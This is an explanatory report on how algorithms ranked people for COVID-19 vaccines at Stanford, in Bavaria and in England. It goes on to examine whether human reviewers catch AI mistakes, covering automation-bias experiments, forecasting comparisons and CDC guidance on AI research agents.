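A low place in the queue for the first COVID-19 vaccines could do more harm than an unnecessary border test, because it could leave someone unprotected for weeks during a winter wave. That winter, Stanford University's hospital in California and the German state of Bavaria each used a formula much simpler than Eva to decide who went first, and both formulas left high-risk people waiting. In England, a risk model called QCovid moved 1.7 million people up the vaccine queue and onto a list of those the health service advised to stay at home.

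### Seven of Stanford's 1,300 residents

Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses for its first round of vaccinations, which began on 18 December 2020. It ranked staff by a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). According to GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, employees got points for age, including for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger. They got additional points for their job and department, depending on the prevalence of COVID-19, the percentage of tests that were positive and the percentage of tests collected. The score also took state health guidelines into account.

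The job points were a rough guide to exposure, but no input recorded whether someone was treating COVID-19 patients in person. Residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, did much of that work and moved between units to do it. They said they had no assigned "location" and therefore scored zero points, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). They also got fewer points for age because they were younger. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents made the list. Residents, who inserted patients' breathing tubes, complained that higher-ranking doctors with less exposure had taken their place, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020).

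The fault was easy to miss because it depended on the number of doses. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents and fellows ranked in the first 10,000. But there were only 5,000 doses, and the leaders had not realised that almost no residents were in the first 5,000. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, suggested a test that would have revealed the problem. The hospital could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked them to enter their age, job and level of training, and looked at who ranked highest.

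Adding a variable for exposure would not have settled the order, because Stanford also had to choose what it wanted the vaccine to prevent. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, infer that the formula gave preventing deaths priority over preventing infections. Imagine a 68-year-old doctor who works from home. She has a 1% chance of catching the virus before the next delivery of vaccine, and a 1.5% chance of dying if she does. A 29-year-old resident on a COVID-19 ward has a 15% chance of catching it and a 0.02% chance of dying. For 10,000 people like each of them, these invented risks give:

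| | Expected infections | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor aged 68, working from home | 100 | 1.5 |
| Resident aged 29, on a COVID-19 ward | 1,500 | 0.3 |

Even if it measured exposure correctly, a hospital would vaccinate the older doctor first if it aimed only to prevent deaths among its own staff, and the resident first if it aimed to prevent infections. Niraj Sehgal, chief medical officer of Stanford's hospital, defended it with a similar point, saying that different weights would have put different groups last.

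Hospital staff were getting vaccines before the general public because their work exposed them to the virus. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, pointed out that Stanford had applied an age rule to people chosen for their supposed exposure. A 68-year-old employee who worked from home was in much the same position as other 68-year-olds, most of whom were still waiting for a vaccine. Residents who caught the virus could also pass it to patients. The residents had the better argument about who the first delivery was meant for.

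Accounts differ on how the list was reviewed. Sehgal told The Stanford Daily that the first lists were for review but "became published and interpreted as final", and that leaders began correcting them on Thursday 17 December. By his account, the list went out before anyone had finished reviewing it. That night, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had found the error on Tuesday, three days before the first injection, and decided not to revise the list. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) quotes their letter and a neurology resident who said that people had reviewed the results several times. Sehgal would not say whether leaders had known of an error before they released the lists.

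Residents had no formal way to appeal. Those who contacted the hospital's vaccine task force said it did not change the list. The reporter Karen Hao said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents had taken part in the decision and that the hospital had no way for staff to give feedback. Residents learned part of the reason for the list second-hand, in an email from a chief resident.

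They protested on the Friday. The Stanford Daily put the crowd at over 200, and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) put it at about 100. Tim Morrison, a manager, told the protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". The hospital's leaders apologised by email the same day and took "complete responsibility".

The correction began that evening in some disorder, with staff queuing for the remaining doses. Department heads then named their most exposed staff, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. Chief residents helped design a new method that sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure and still considered age and illness.

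The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had used a cruder method from the start. Doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in the high-risk areas, including the cleaners, into one priority group. One surgeon in training told the San Francisco Chronicle that a lottery had given her one of the first appointments. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and resident doctors.

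### Random ages in Bavaria

Bavaria's booking system, BayIMCO, had to rank a more varied group. The first priority group included everyone aged 80 or over and younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. Germany's vaccine commission, STIKO, had not ranked people within the group, so Bavaria needed its own rule. People aged 80 or over got a score equal to their age, while younger people got a random number from 80 to 100, according to Lünich and Kieslich. People with higher scores got appointments sooner.

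This rule was hardest on people who had only just turned 80. If all 21 whole numbers from 80 to 100 are equally likely, 19 of them beat an 81-year-old's score, so a younger member of the group would outrank her about 90% of the time. For someone aged *a*, between 80 and 100, the chance is

(100 − a)/21

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide by journalists at the public broadcaster that investigated the system, gives the random range as roughly 80 to 90. The choice of range makes a large difference to people in their mid-80s but much less to the youngest:

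| Age | Chance that a younger person ranks higher, draws from 80 to 100 | The same, draws from 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 91% |
| 81 | 90% | 82% |
| 85 | 71% | 45% |
| 90 | 48% | 0% |

The broadcaster also reports that the random values followed the age distribution of the priority group. More people are 80 than 90, so low values would have been more common and the chances in the right-hand column somewhat lower.

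That version of the rule is meant to mix younger and older people evenly through the queue, which is sensible. If the younger people's random scores have the same distribution as the older people's ages, neither group waits longer on average. If every score from 80 to 100 were equally likely instead, about half of the younger people would score 90 or more, an age that few of the older people had reached. Under both versions, though, an 80-year-old starts near the bottom. If the state wanted over-80s to go first because age made the virus so dangerous to them, it should have checked how long they would wait under the rule.

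The fault came to light through a married couple near Munich. Peter S., aged 81, had received his first dose, but his wife Erika, aged 80, had been waiting for weeks while some of her younger friends were already vaccinated. With the couple's consent, reporters looked at their database entries in the local vaccination centre. They also conducted interviews at other centres and put questions to the health ministry. Bayerischer Rundfunk says the random scores were possibly the reason for Erika's wait.

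That caution is right, because vaccine supply also favoured the young. Early in 2021 the district of Straubing-Bogen was mostly receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Germany then gave only to people under 65. Once the younger people in the first group had received it, remaining doses went to under-65s in the next group, even if some over-80s were still waiting. The district explained this clearly in a notice to residents, *Die wichtigsten Fragen rund um das Thema Impfen* (2021).

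The district was less able to explain the ranking. It told residents that local centres had no influence on the algorithm and that nobody could predict when a particular person would get an appointment. It also said that a 92-year-old would not automatically come before an 81-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with a score equal to age. Perhaps local officials did not know the formula either.

In a statement on 25 March, *Gesundheitsministerium weist Kritik an BayIMCO zurück*, the state's health ministry rejected the criticism (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Gesundheit und Pflege, 2021). It said that the algorithm was balanced and fair, and that everyone over 80 would be invited according to their age. That could be true of the order among the over-80s, but the ministry did not mention that they were competing with younger people who had random scores, so its statement did not explain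 why some over-80s were still waiting.

The ministry said it kept the details secret to prevent abuse and manipulation. That risk was real if the system drew a new number for every registration, because someone who knew the rule could register several times in the hope of a high number. The ministry acknowledged that some people had registered more than once. But it could have blocked duplicate registrations and published the rule, and knowing the formula would not have let anyone change their date of birth.

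By that date the delay was over for most people. About 68% of Bavarians over 80 had received a first dose. Of the more than 500,000 over-80s who had registered, about 8,900 (fewer than 2%) were still waiting for an invitation, and some of those were duplicate entries. The ministry was adding a reminder for people who had registered online, and some centres had started phoning the over-80s. These measures helped people who had been missed, but the ministry announced no change to the scores.

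Bavaria did have a commission that decided individual applications from 1 March. Bayerisches Ärzteblatt (2021), a journal for the state's doctors, describes the commission's weekly two-hour video meetings. The commission might have helped someone whose illness belonged in a higher priority group. It is harder to see how it could have helped Erika S., who was already in the highest group and whose problem was her place within it.

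### A risk score for every patient

QCovid had a harder task than the other two formulas, which was to estimate how vulnerable each patient was to COVID-19. Oxford University developed it at the request of Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. It used factors such as patients' existing illnesses, their ethnicity and how deprived their area was. In February 2021 NHS Digital, which managed the health service's data, used the model to add 1.7 million people to the Shielded Patient List, and they also got priority for vaccination. People on the list were advised to shield, which meant staying at home and avoiding other people as far as possible. *The rule of trust* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022) gives this account.

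A high score brought an earlier vaccine but also months of advice to avoid other people, so an error in either direction could do harm. A patient whose medical record still lists a serious illness that a doctor later ruled out might stop seeing her grandchildren for no reason. If her record omits an illness she does have, she may hear nothing and so have no reason to complain. Stanford's residents could see which colleagues had been invited, and Erika S. could compare herself with her husband and friends, but a patient whose score comes from a private medical record has no such comparison.

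Telling such a patient that "a model assessed you as high risk" would not help her find the mistake. She would need to know which entries in her record raised the score, and someone with the authority to correct them. A doctor who knows her could do both, if the system allowed doctors to use their judgement.

### What fifty jurors asked for

In July 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, put questions like these to two citizens' juries. Each had 25 members, who met online for two and a half hours a day over four days. The organisers recruited them to reflect the UK's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and regions, but included a larger share of people who were clinically vulnerable to COVID-19. The jurors heard experts argue for and against vaccine passports, a plan to share patients' records, and risk scoring, with QCovid as the example,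 and then discussed what good practice would require.

The jurors were less divided about risk scores than about vaccine passports. They thought scores could help target vaccination better and relieve pressure on hospitals. They also worried that scores might stigmatise people marked as risky, or give doctors false confidence. One juror described automation bias, fearing that such systems would have no checks "because everyone will rely on them".

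Their conditions for using risk scores in a pandemic included:

- human discretion over the advice each person receives, as part of clinical and local decisions
- an audit of how the system defines risk and how good its data are, with a process for correcting errors
- clearer communication about what the scores are for and what will happen to them later
- limits that keep the scores and their data within medical care and research
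- practical support for the people a system identifies as vulnerable

Some also wanted a time limit. Once everybody had received a vaccine, one juror said, there was no further need for the scores.

Discretion and error correction would also have helped at Stanford and in Bavaria. A clinic manager in Straubing-Bogen who could see that an 80-year-old had waited for weeks should have been able to move her up the list. Local discretion also lets a manager move up a friend, but recording each change and the reason for it would reduce that risk without returning every decision to a central formula.

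Fifty people are too few to show what share of the country holds a view, and the Institute did not report its findings as percentages. After ten hours with expert witnesses, the jurors knew more about risk scores than most of the public. Their conclusions are therefore better evidence of what people ask for once they understand a system than of how people would react to a letter based on its results. The jurors met five months after QCovid had changed the shielding list, so they could not influence that decision.

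### The algorithm, the rule or the explanation

The evidence on how these systems affected trust comes from complaints, interviews and the juries, not from surveys taken before and after. It gives little reason to think that using an algorithm was enough to cause the anger. People in the German survey experiment found a vaccine plan about as legitimate from a computer as from an expert commission. UCSF's priority group and lottery were also an algorithm, in the sense of a fixed procedure, and two workers there told the San Francisco Chronicle that they appreciated the rollout. A third, a nurse, had complained at first, but about its speed. If Stanford's leaders had written the same list by hand, the residents would have been just as unprotected.

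People wrote the rules that did the direct harm, but putting a rule into software can make its faults harder to notice and correct. Ross and Brodwin therefore go slightly too far when they compare blaming Stanford's algorithm to blaming a hammer for missing the nail. A department head asked to name the staff most exposed to COVID-19 would be unlikely to leave out nearly every resident, but at Stanford a score calculated to two decimal places hid that omission. In Bavaria, the staff who met the people waiting could not change the central ranking.

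Much of the avoidable damage to trust probably came from how officials handled the error. In their letter, the chief residents complained about the error and also that leaders had reportedly known about it for days. Officials then blamed the algorithm, which added another grievance. The neurology resident answered that "algorithms are made by people" and that whoever approved the results was responsible. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in medical algorithms at Berkeley, told the San Francisco Chronicle that nobody should hide behind an error in an algorithm they had designed.

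The jurors were more willing to trust the health service and local bodies than politicians. When they discussed accountability, they brought up Dominic Cummings's lockdown journey, which had nothing to do with software. People who think officials exempt themselves from the rules may doubt a risk score from those officials even if it is accurate.

Stanford at least admitted the fault within days and gave residents a part in the new plan. Sharif Vakili, one of the protesters, said he was pleased with the response and thought the leaders felt terrible about what had happened. Other protesters may have disagreed, and he may have found it easier to forgive because the hospital was by then vaccinating residents quickly. Bavaria's ministry defended its rule but would not publish it, even though it was short enough to print on the appointment letter.

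## Do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

If the vaccine list was reviewed repeatedly, as the neurology resident at Stanford said, the reviewers missed a fault that the residents noticed at once. The reviewers may still have been careful, because catching a system's mistake takes information, time, authority and skill, and a review procedure can leave reviewers without one or more of these.

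Reviewers need information from outside the system to catch its mistakes. An epidemiologist who must approve a forecast of 300 hospital admissions can ring the largest hospitals and ask whether their emergency departments are filling up. If she has only the case data that the system used, she will probably find its forecast reasonable even when it is wrong. She also needs time to make those calls. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that reviewers work "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

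Reviewers also need the authority to change the result, which staff at Bavaria's vaccination centres lacked. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) say in *AI and Human Oversight* that this authority includes the independence to challenge a system's output instead of treating it as infallible. They concede that review can delay urgent decisions.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to tell good output from bad. Greek officials could check Eva's estimates with a calculator, but a fluent summary from a language model is much harder to check without reading the documents it summarizes.

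*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight that distinguishes checking single outputs from monitoring a system's behaviour over many outputs. At Stanford, a reviewer who checked one employee's score at a time could have found every score plausible. The fault became obvious only when someone counted the residents among the first 5,000 names.

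### Doctors who followed bad advice

Medicine offers some of the clearest experiments on automation bias, because researchers know the correct diagnosis and can plant errors in the advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 40 mammograms looked, each with an AI suggestion that was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

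People may follow bad advice whether or not they think it came from a machine. In an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and others, all the advice came from people, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. So if a health authority replaced its AI system's drafts with a junior colleague's, its reviewers might defer to them about as much.

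A second AI system might not be an impartial reviewer either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* put an AI agent in the radiologist's position and found that its response to false findings depended on their supposed source. The paper cautions that its comparison of sources was less clean than Gaube's.

Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

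Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, the loss on those three would have been about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the other three.

However, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference could exist because good advice helped one group rather than because bad advice misled the other. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and struggled alone would also have scored worse than a colleague who received a correct one. The trial shows how much lower physicians scored when the advice contained errors, but not how much of that gap was due to automation bias.

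*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to measuring the bias itself, because it recorded experts' judgements before they saw the AI's answer. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer on whether the percentage was above or below 25% to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, a net increase of nine wrong answers.

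The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). That figure understates how easily the experts were misled, because the 560 include every case in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. An official with ten minutes to approve a forecast might therefore accept bad advice no more often than one with an hour, but make a larger error when they do. This part of the analysis is only descriptive, because too little data remained for a formal test.

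The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An approval screen with one button for "accept" and a page-long form for "change" would therefore be a bad design, even if the form is meant to make reviewers justify their changes.

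### Advice that suits the reviewer

Reviewers who do not defer to machines in general may still accept advice that fits their existing beliefs. In experiments about evaluating teachers, people saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

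A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this selective pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

Professional reviewers did not prevent discrimination in a larger experiment published by the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's research service. According to the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one programmed to be fair. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

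In an epidemic, the same tendency could affect forecasts as well as decisions about individuals. An official who dislikes school closures might question every assumption behind a forecast of 400 deaths but approve a forecast of 50 without checking it. Her department could report a respectable number of overrides, but they would skew its forecasts downward. To detect this, a supervisor would have to compare how often she raised and lowered forecasts, and check which changes proved right.

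### How a reviewer can add errors

Even an impartial reviewer who catches most mistakes can make the final results worse. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong ones but also spoils 15% of the right ones. On average, she fixes seven mistakes and introduces 13.5 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 16.5.

If 40 of the 100 are wrong, as might happen when a new strain appears, the same reviewer fixes 28 and spoils nine. The number of errors falls from 40 to 21. In general,

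errors after review = e · (1 − c) + (100 − e) · s

where e is the number of wrong recommendations per 100, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right ones that she spoils. For this reviewer:

| Wrong before review | Mistakes she misses | Good advice she spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.25 | 15.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
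| 40 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

If a reviewer corrects c% of a system's wrong recommendations and spoils s% of its right ones, review reduces errors only when more than 100 · s/(s + c) in every 100 recommendations are wrong. With c at 70 and s at 15, that threshold is about 17.6. As the system improves, the same reviewer corrects fewer mistakes and introduces more. If only five in 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 70% of them must spoil fewer than 3.7% of the right ones to reduce errors overall.

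The calculation assumes that every justified override produces the right answer. This is always true when there are only two options, such as testing a traveller or letting her through, but a wrong forecast can be replaced with another wrong one. An epidemiologist may correctly reject a forecast of 300 admissions as too low and replace it with 900 when the real number will be 500. If only half of the justified overrides produced the right answer, errors would fall from 40 to 35 instead of 21.

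The calculation also counts all errors equally. A health authority might reasonably accept several unnecessary border tests to catch one infected traveller, and would then want a reviewer who overrides more often. The calculation treats c and s as fixed, although a new strain could make the reviewer's experience less reliable too.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. He concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

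He then argues that the policies themselves do harm. If legislators believe a person will catch the mistakes, they may permit an algorithm they would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or unfair. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the result, so the policies would protect the people who chose the algorithm more than the people it ranks.

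Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned form of human review works. The public could then examine this case, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the case had democratic approval. Under this proposal, Bavaria would have had to publish its random scores before anyone received an appointment.

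His objection is strongest where reviewers have little to go on except the system's output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is a counterexample. It studied American hotline workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the program sometimes showed them the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the details of the report itself.

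Green's timetable is also hard to follow during an epidemic. A three-month public review would have outlasted much of Greece's tourist season. Between epidemics, however, an agency could review the tools it expects to need, such as a bed forecast or a formula for ranking vaccine recipients. If it had to build a tool in an emergency, the agency could at least spend a few days testing its reviewers on past cases. This would be a weaker safeguard than Green wants, but unlike a promise of human oversight, it would produce estimates of c and s.

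### People against models

Reviewers of epidemic forecasts have one advantage over the doctors in these experiments, because the right answer is usually known within weeks. Researchers can therefore compare people's forecasts with those of models, using the same deadlines and targets.

The largest collection of forecasts from the pandemic is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week, the Hub combined the latest submissions into one forecast, called an ensemble, and the CDC published it. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* explains that for much of this time the ensemble was the median of the models' predictions, so one extreme forecast could not change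 it much.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the ensemble's forecasts of deaths were more consistently accurate than those of individual models. But *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that an ensemble did well there in autumn 2020 without clearly beating the single models.

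For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast cases and deaths every week from October 2020 to March 2021, to find out what models added to human judgement. The participants used a web application to draw their forecasts and show how uncertain they were. The team averaged these into a crowd forecast and compared it with an ensemble that combined five models on average.

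They judged both with a score that rewards accuracy and honest uncertainty. For a single range, it is

score = (upper end − lower end) + (2/α) · (distance of the outcome outside the range)

A lower score is better, and α is the chance the forecaster gave of the true number falling outside the range, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 9,000 to 11,000 cases and the actual number is 12,000. The score is 2,000 + 20 · 1,000 = 22,000. A colleague who gave a range of 7,000 to 13,000 scores 6,000. The full score combines the scores for many such ranges with the error of the central estimate.

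For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's score for cases was 11% better than the ensemble's, but its score for deaths was 26% worse. People seem to have been good at using news that the models lacked. None of the forecasts predicted the November turning point in German cases, but the crowd adjusted fastest, possibly because participants knew about a partial lockdown and stricter rules for testing. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, and a computer can estimate that relationship better than a person can.

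The crowd was also overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the actual number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The models' ranges for cases were also too narrow, but less so. A reviewer might therefore improve a forecast's central number while making its range worse.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the exercise with 90 participants in the summer of 2021. This time the result depended on how they measured error. Mistakes near the July peak dominated the score when they measured error in numbers of cases. They also used a proportional measure, which penalised a forecast of half the true number equally at any stage of the wave. The models tended to predict fewer cases than people did, which hurt their score less on the first measure than on the second.

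The table gives the crowd's score two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's. People did better where the number is below 1:

| Comparison | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, 2020–2021 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, 2021, errors in absolute numbers | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, 2021, errors in proportion | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A hospital manager counting beds might care more about absolute errors, while an official who needs early warning of a wave might care more about proportional ones. The two could look at the same results and disagree about whether human judgement had helped.

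Neither experiment represents the public or a typical health department. In the German and Polish study, usually only about six people forecast each target, and the only two who took part every week also co-wrote the paper. In the UK study, 22% of the forecasts came from its own authors. Participants could also consult models, so neither study tested unaided judgement.

Other comparisons gave mixed results too. Human forecasters beat models at predicting two American influenza seasons but did worse with an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was new to most of the Americas. In *Chimeric forecasting*, crowds from two forecasting platforms in the United States matched the models on COVID-19 cases but not on deaths. The chikungunya result suggests that people won't necessarily do best in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a health authority would rely on them most.

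Some participants in the UK study did a task similar to reviewing. They adjusted a program's estimate of the reproduction number (how many people each infected person infects), and the program then calculated cases and deaths. Their case forecasts were about as good as direct ones, but for deaths their score in absolute terms was 2.1 times the ensemble's. The application showed them the effect of their adjustment on cases but not on deaths, and they could not change the assumed share of cases who die. Before approving a change, reviewers should be able to see how it affects every result that matters.

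### AI forecasts

These comparisons used models from 2020 and 2021, so they show little about how people would do against AI now. Google's AI system wrote programs that had about 10% less error than the CDC-coordinated ensemble, but only in a retrospective test, whereas the crowds of 2020 and 2021 made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome.

Results from a live season such as 2025/26, for influenza as well as COVID-19, would be stronger evidence, because a team would have to commit to a forecast every week using incomplete figures that hospitals might later revise. The team could also have human reviewers adjust a randomly chosen half of the AI forecasts and then score both halves, which would show directly whether review improved the forecasts.

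A good average over ordinary seasons is still weak evidence of how a system will handle a new strain. An AI system could cut bad forecasts from 10 in 100 to five in most winters and still get 40 in 100 wrong in the winter when hospitals fill up. The reviewer in the earlier example would do more harm than before in the ordinary winters. She would be badly needed when the hospitals filled, but by then she would have had years of good reason to trust the system.

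### Designing a better review

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's output is a simple safeguard. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts who did this reached a final judgement on the same side of the threshold as their first in most cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the practice prevented, because nobody can count changes of mind among people who never made a first judgement. The practice takes time, so a department with hundreds of outputs a day might use it for a random one in ten.

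A department that records what the reviewer thought, what the system recommended and what happened can calculate how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer corrected and how many good recommendations she made worse. The records must include the recommendations that reviewers accepted as well as those they overrode, since a mistake that nobody noticed leaves no override. This method works well for forecasts, because staff can score the original and adjusted versions a few weeks later. It works less well for a decision to close schools, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

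The evidence that logging improves judgement is only indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account for their decisions to others. A log that managers use only to assign blame could have a different effect, since agreeing with the machine may then be safest for the reviewer.

Warnings about unreliable recommendations have better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The light showed the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. These physicians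 scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light.

An alarm can also keep good recommendations from being reviewed unnecessarily. Suppose it flags 20 of the 100 recommendations, including eight of the 10 wrong ones. The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 5.6 of those eight and spoils 1.8 of the 12 good ones. Errors fall from 10 to 6.2, whereas they rose to 16.5 when she reviewed all 100.

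This design can fail when several AI systems make the same mistake. If all of them learned from mild influenza seasons, they could agree on a forecast that is much too low, and the light would be green. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions should therefore also watch for signs outside the models, such as patients of an unusual age or several days of admissions outside the forecast range. The trial used written cases with planted errors, so it did not test this kind of alarm.

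Rehearsals could show whether the whole review process works before lives depend on it. A health department might give its reviewers 50 old forecasts, 10 of them altered to resemble a season with a new strain, and measure how many of the altered ones they catch and how many good ones they change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to let reviewers see it fail early. But none of these experiments tested such a rehearsal, and the 20-hour course in Pakistan did not stop flawed advice from lowering physicians' scores. A rehearsal should include the people who would have to act on an override, because a reviewer who spots the new strain still has to reach someone who can change the forecast before the governor uses it.

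## How do health agencies supervise AI now, and who answers for the result?

Health agencies use policies and guidance to decide who checks an AI system's output and who can change it. They published a good deal of both in 2026. In March, the CDC released its first AI strategy, along with advice for state, tribal and local health departments on using AI agents for research.

### The CDC's advice on research agents

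The CDC counted 103 uses of AI at the end of 2025. That was about twice the 50 in fiscal year 2024, according to Rogers, the agency's acting deputy chief AI officer, in *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*. FedScoop reported that almost a tenth of the uses were AI agents, about a third of all those in the US health department.

The advice concerns "deep research" agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report with citations. The CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* recommends them for tasks with a clear scope and plenty of open sources, such as comparing state laws or drafting a briefing, provided that an expert can check the result. It advises against them when:

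- the sources are behind a paywall or a login, as many medical journals are
- the task involves data that identify people
- the answer needs statistical precision, as an infection rate or an outbreak scenario does
- the question calls for legal, clinical or ethical judgement
- the department needs a comprehensive literature review
- the instructions are vague
- there is too little time for an expert to check the output

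The last condition would rule out using agents in much of an emergency. Austin's officials had three days between Mark Escott's warning about intensive care and their decision on the field hospital. A department in that position would go against the advice if it used an agent's report that nobody had time to check.

The CDC wants a qualified reviewer to verify a report's sources, facts and conclusions before anyone uses or releases it, and a person to be accountable for the final product. Elsewhere, the same document only advises users to "consider having" an expert review the report. One of the sample prompts also seems to conflict with the document's warning about legal judgement, because it tells the agent to decide whether the CDC may accept the terms of an agreement.

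Checking a report properly could take about as long as the three or four hours of reading that an agent replaces. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 40 citations needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. If she checks only 10 at random, and three of the 40 are false, she will miss all three about 41% of the time. Software can look up whether a cited study exists, but someone still has to read the study to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

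The advice comes from an internal evaluation in 2025. Travis Hoppe, the CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the evaluation found the tool worked in some places and fell short in others, and the list of unsuitable tasks presumably reflects this. But the guidance gives no error rate, and the agency's partner in the evaluation was OpenAI, which sells a deep research tool. The CDC has published an estimate that its staff chatbot helped save over $3.7 million in labour costs, but an error rate would be more useful to a county health officer deciding whether to rely on an agent.

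One of the four main aims of the CDC's *AI Strategy*, which runs to 2030, is to strengthen AI governance and public trust. The objectives under this aim are to publish resources for health departments, control outside companies' systems, comply with privacy and security law, and review existing policies. These could make the CDC's AI more trustworthy, but none of them would show whether the public trusts it.

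### Systems that look for outbreaks

International agencies also use AI to find the first reports of an outbreak. The WHO's platform for this, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), gathers public reports from sources such as ProMED. More than 125 countries and 30 organisations use it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU funds €4 million boost to WHO's pandemic intelligence system*.

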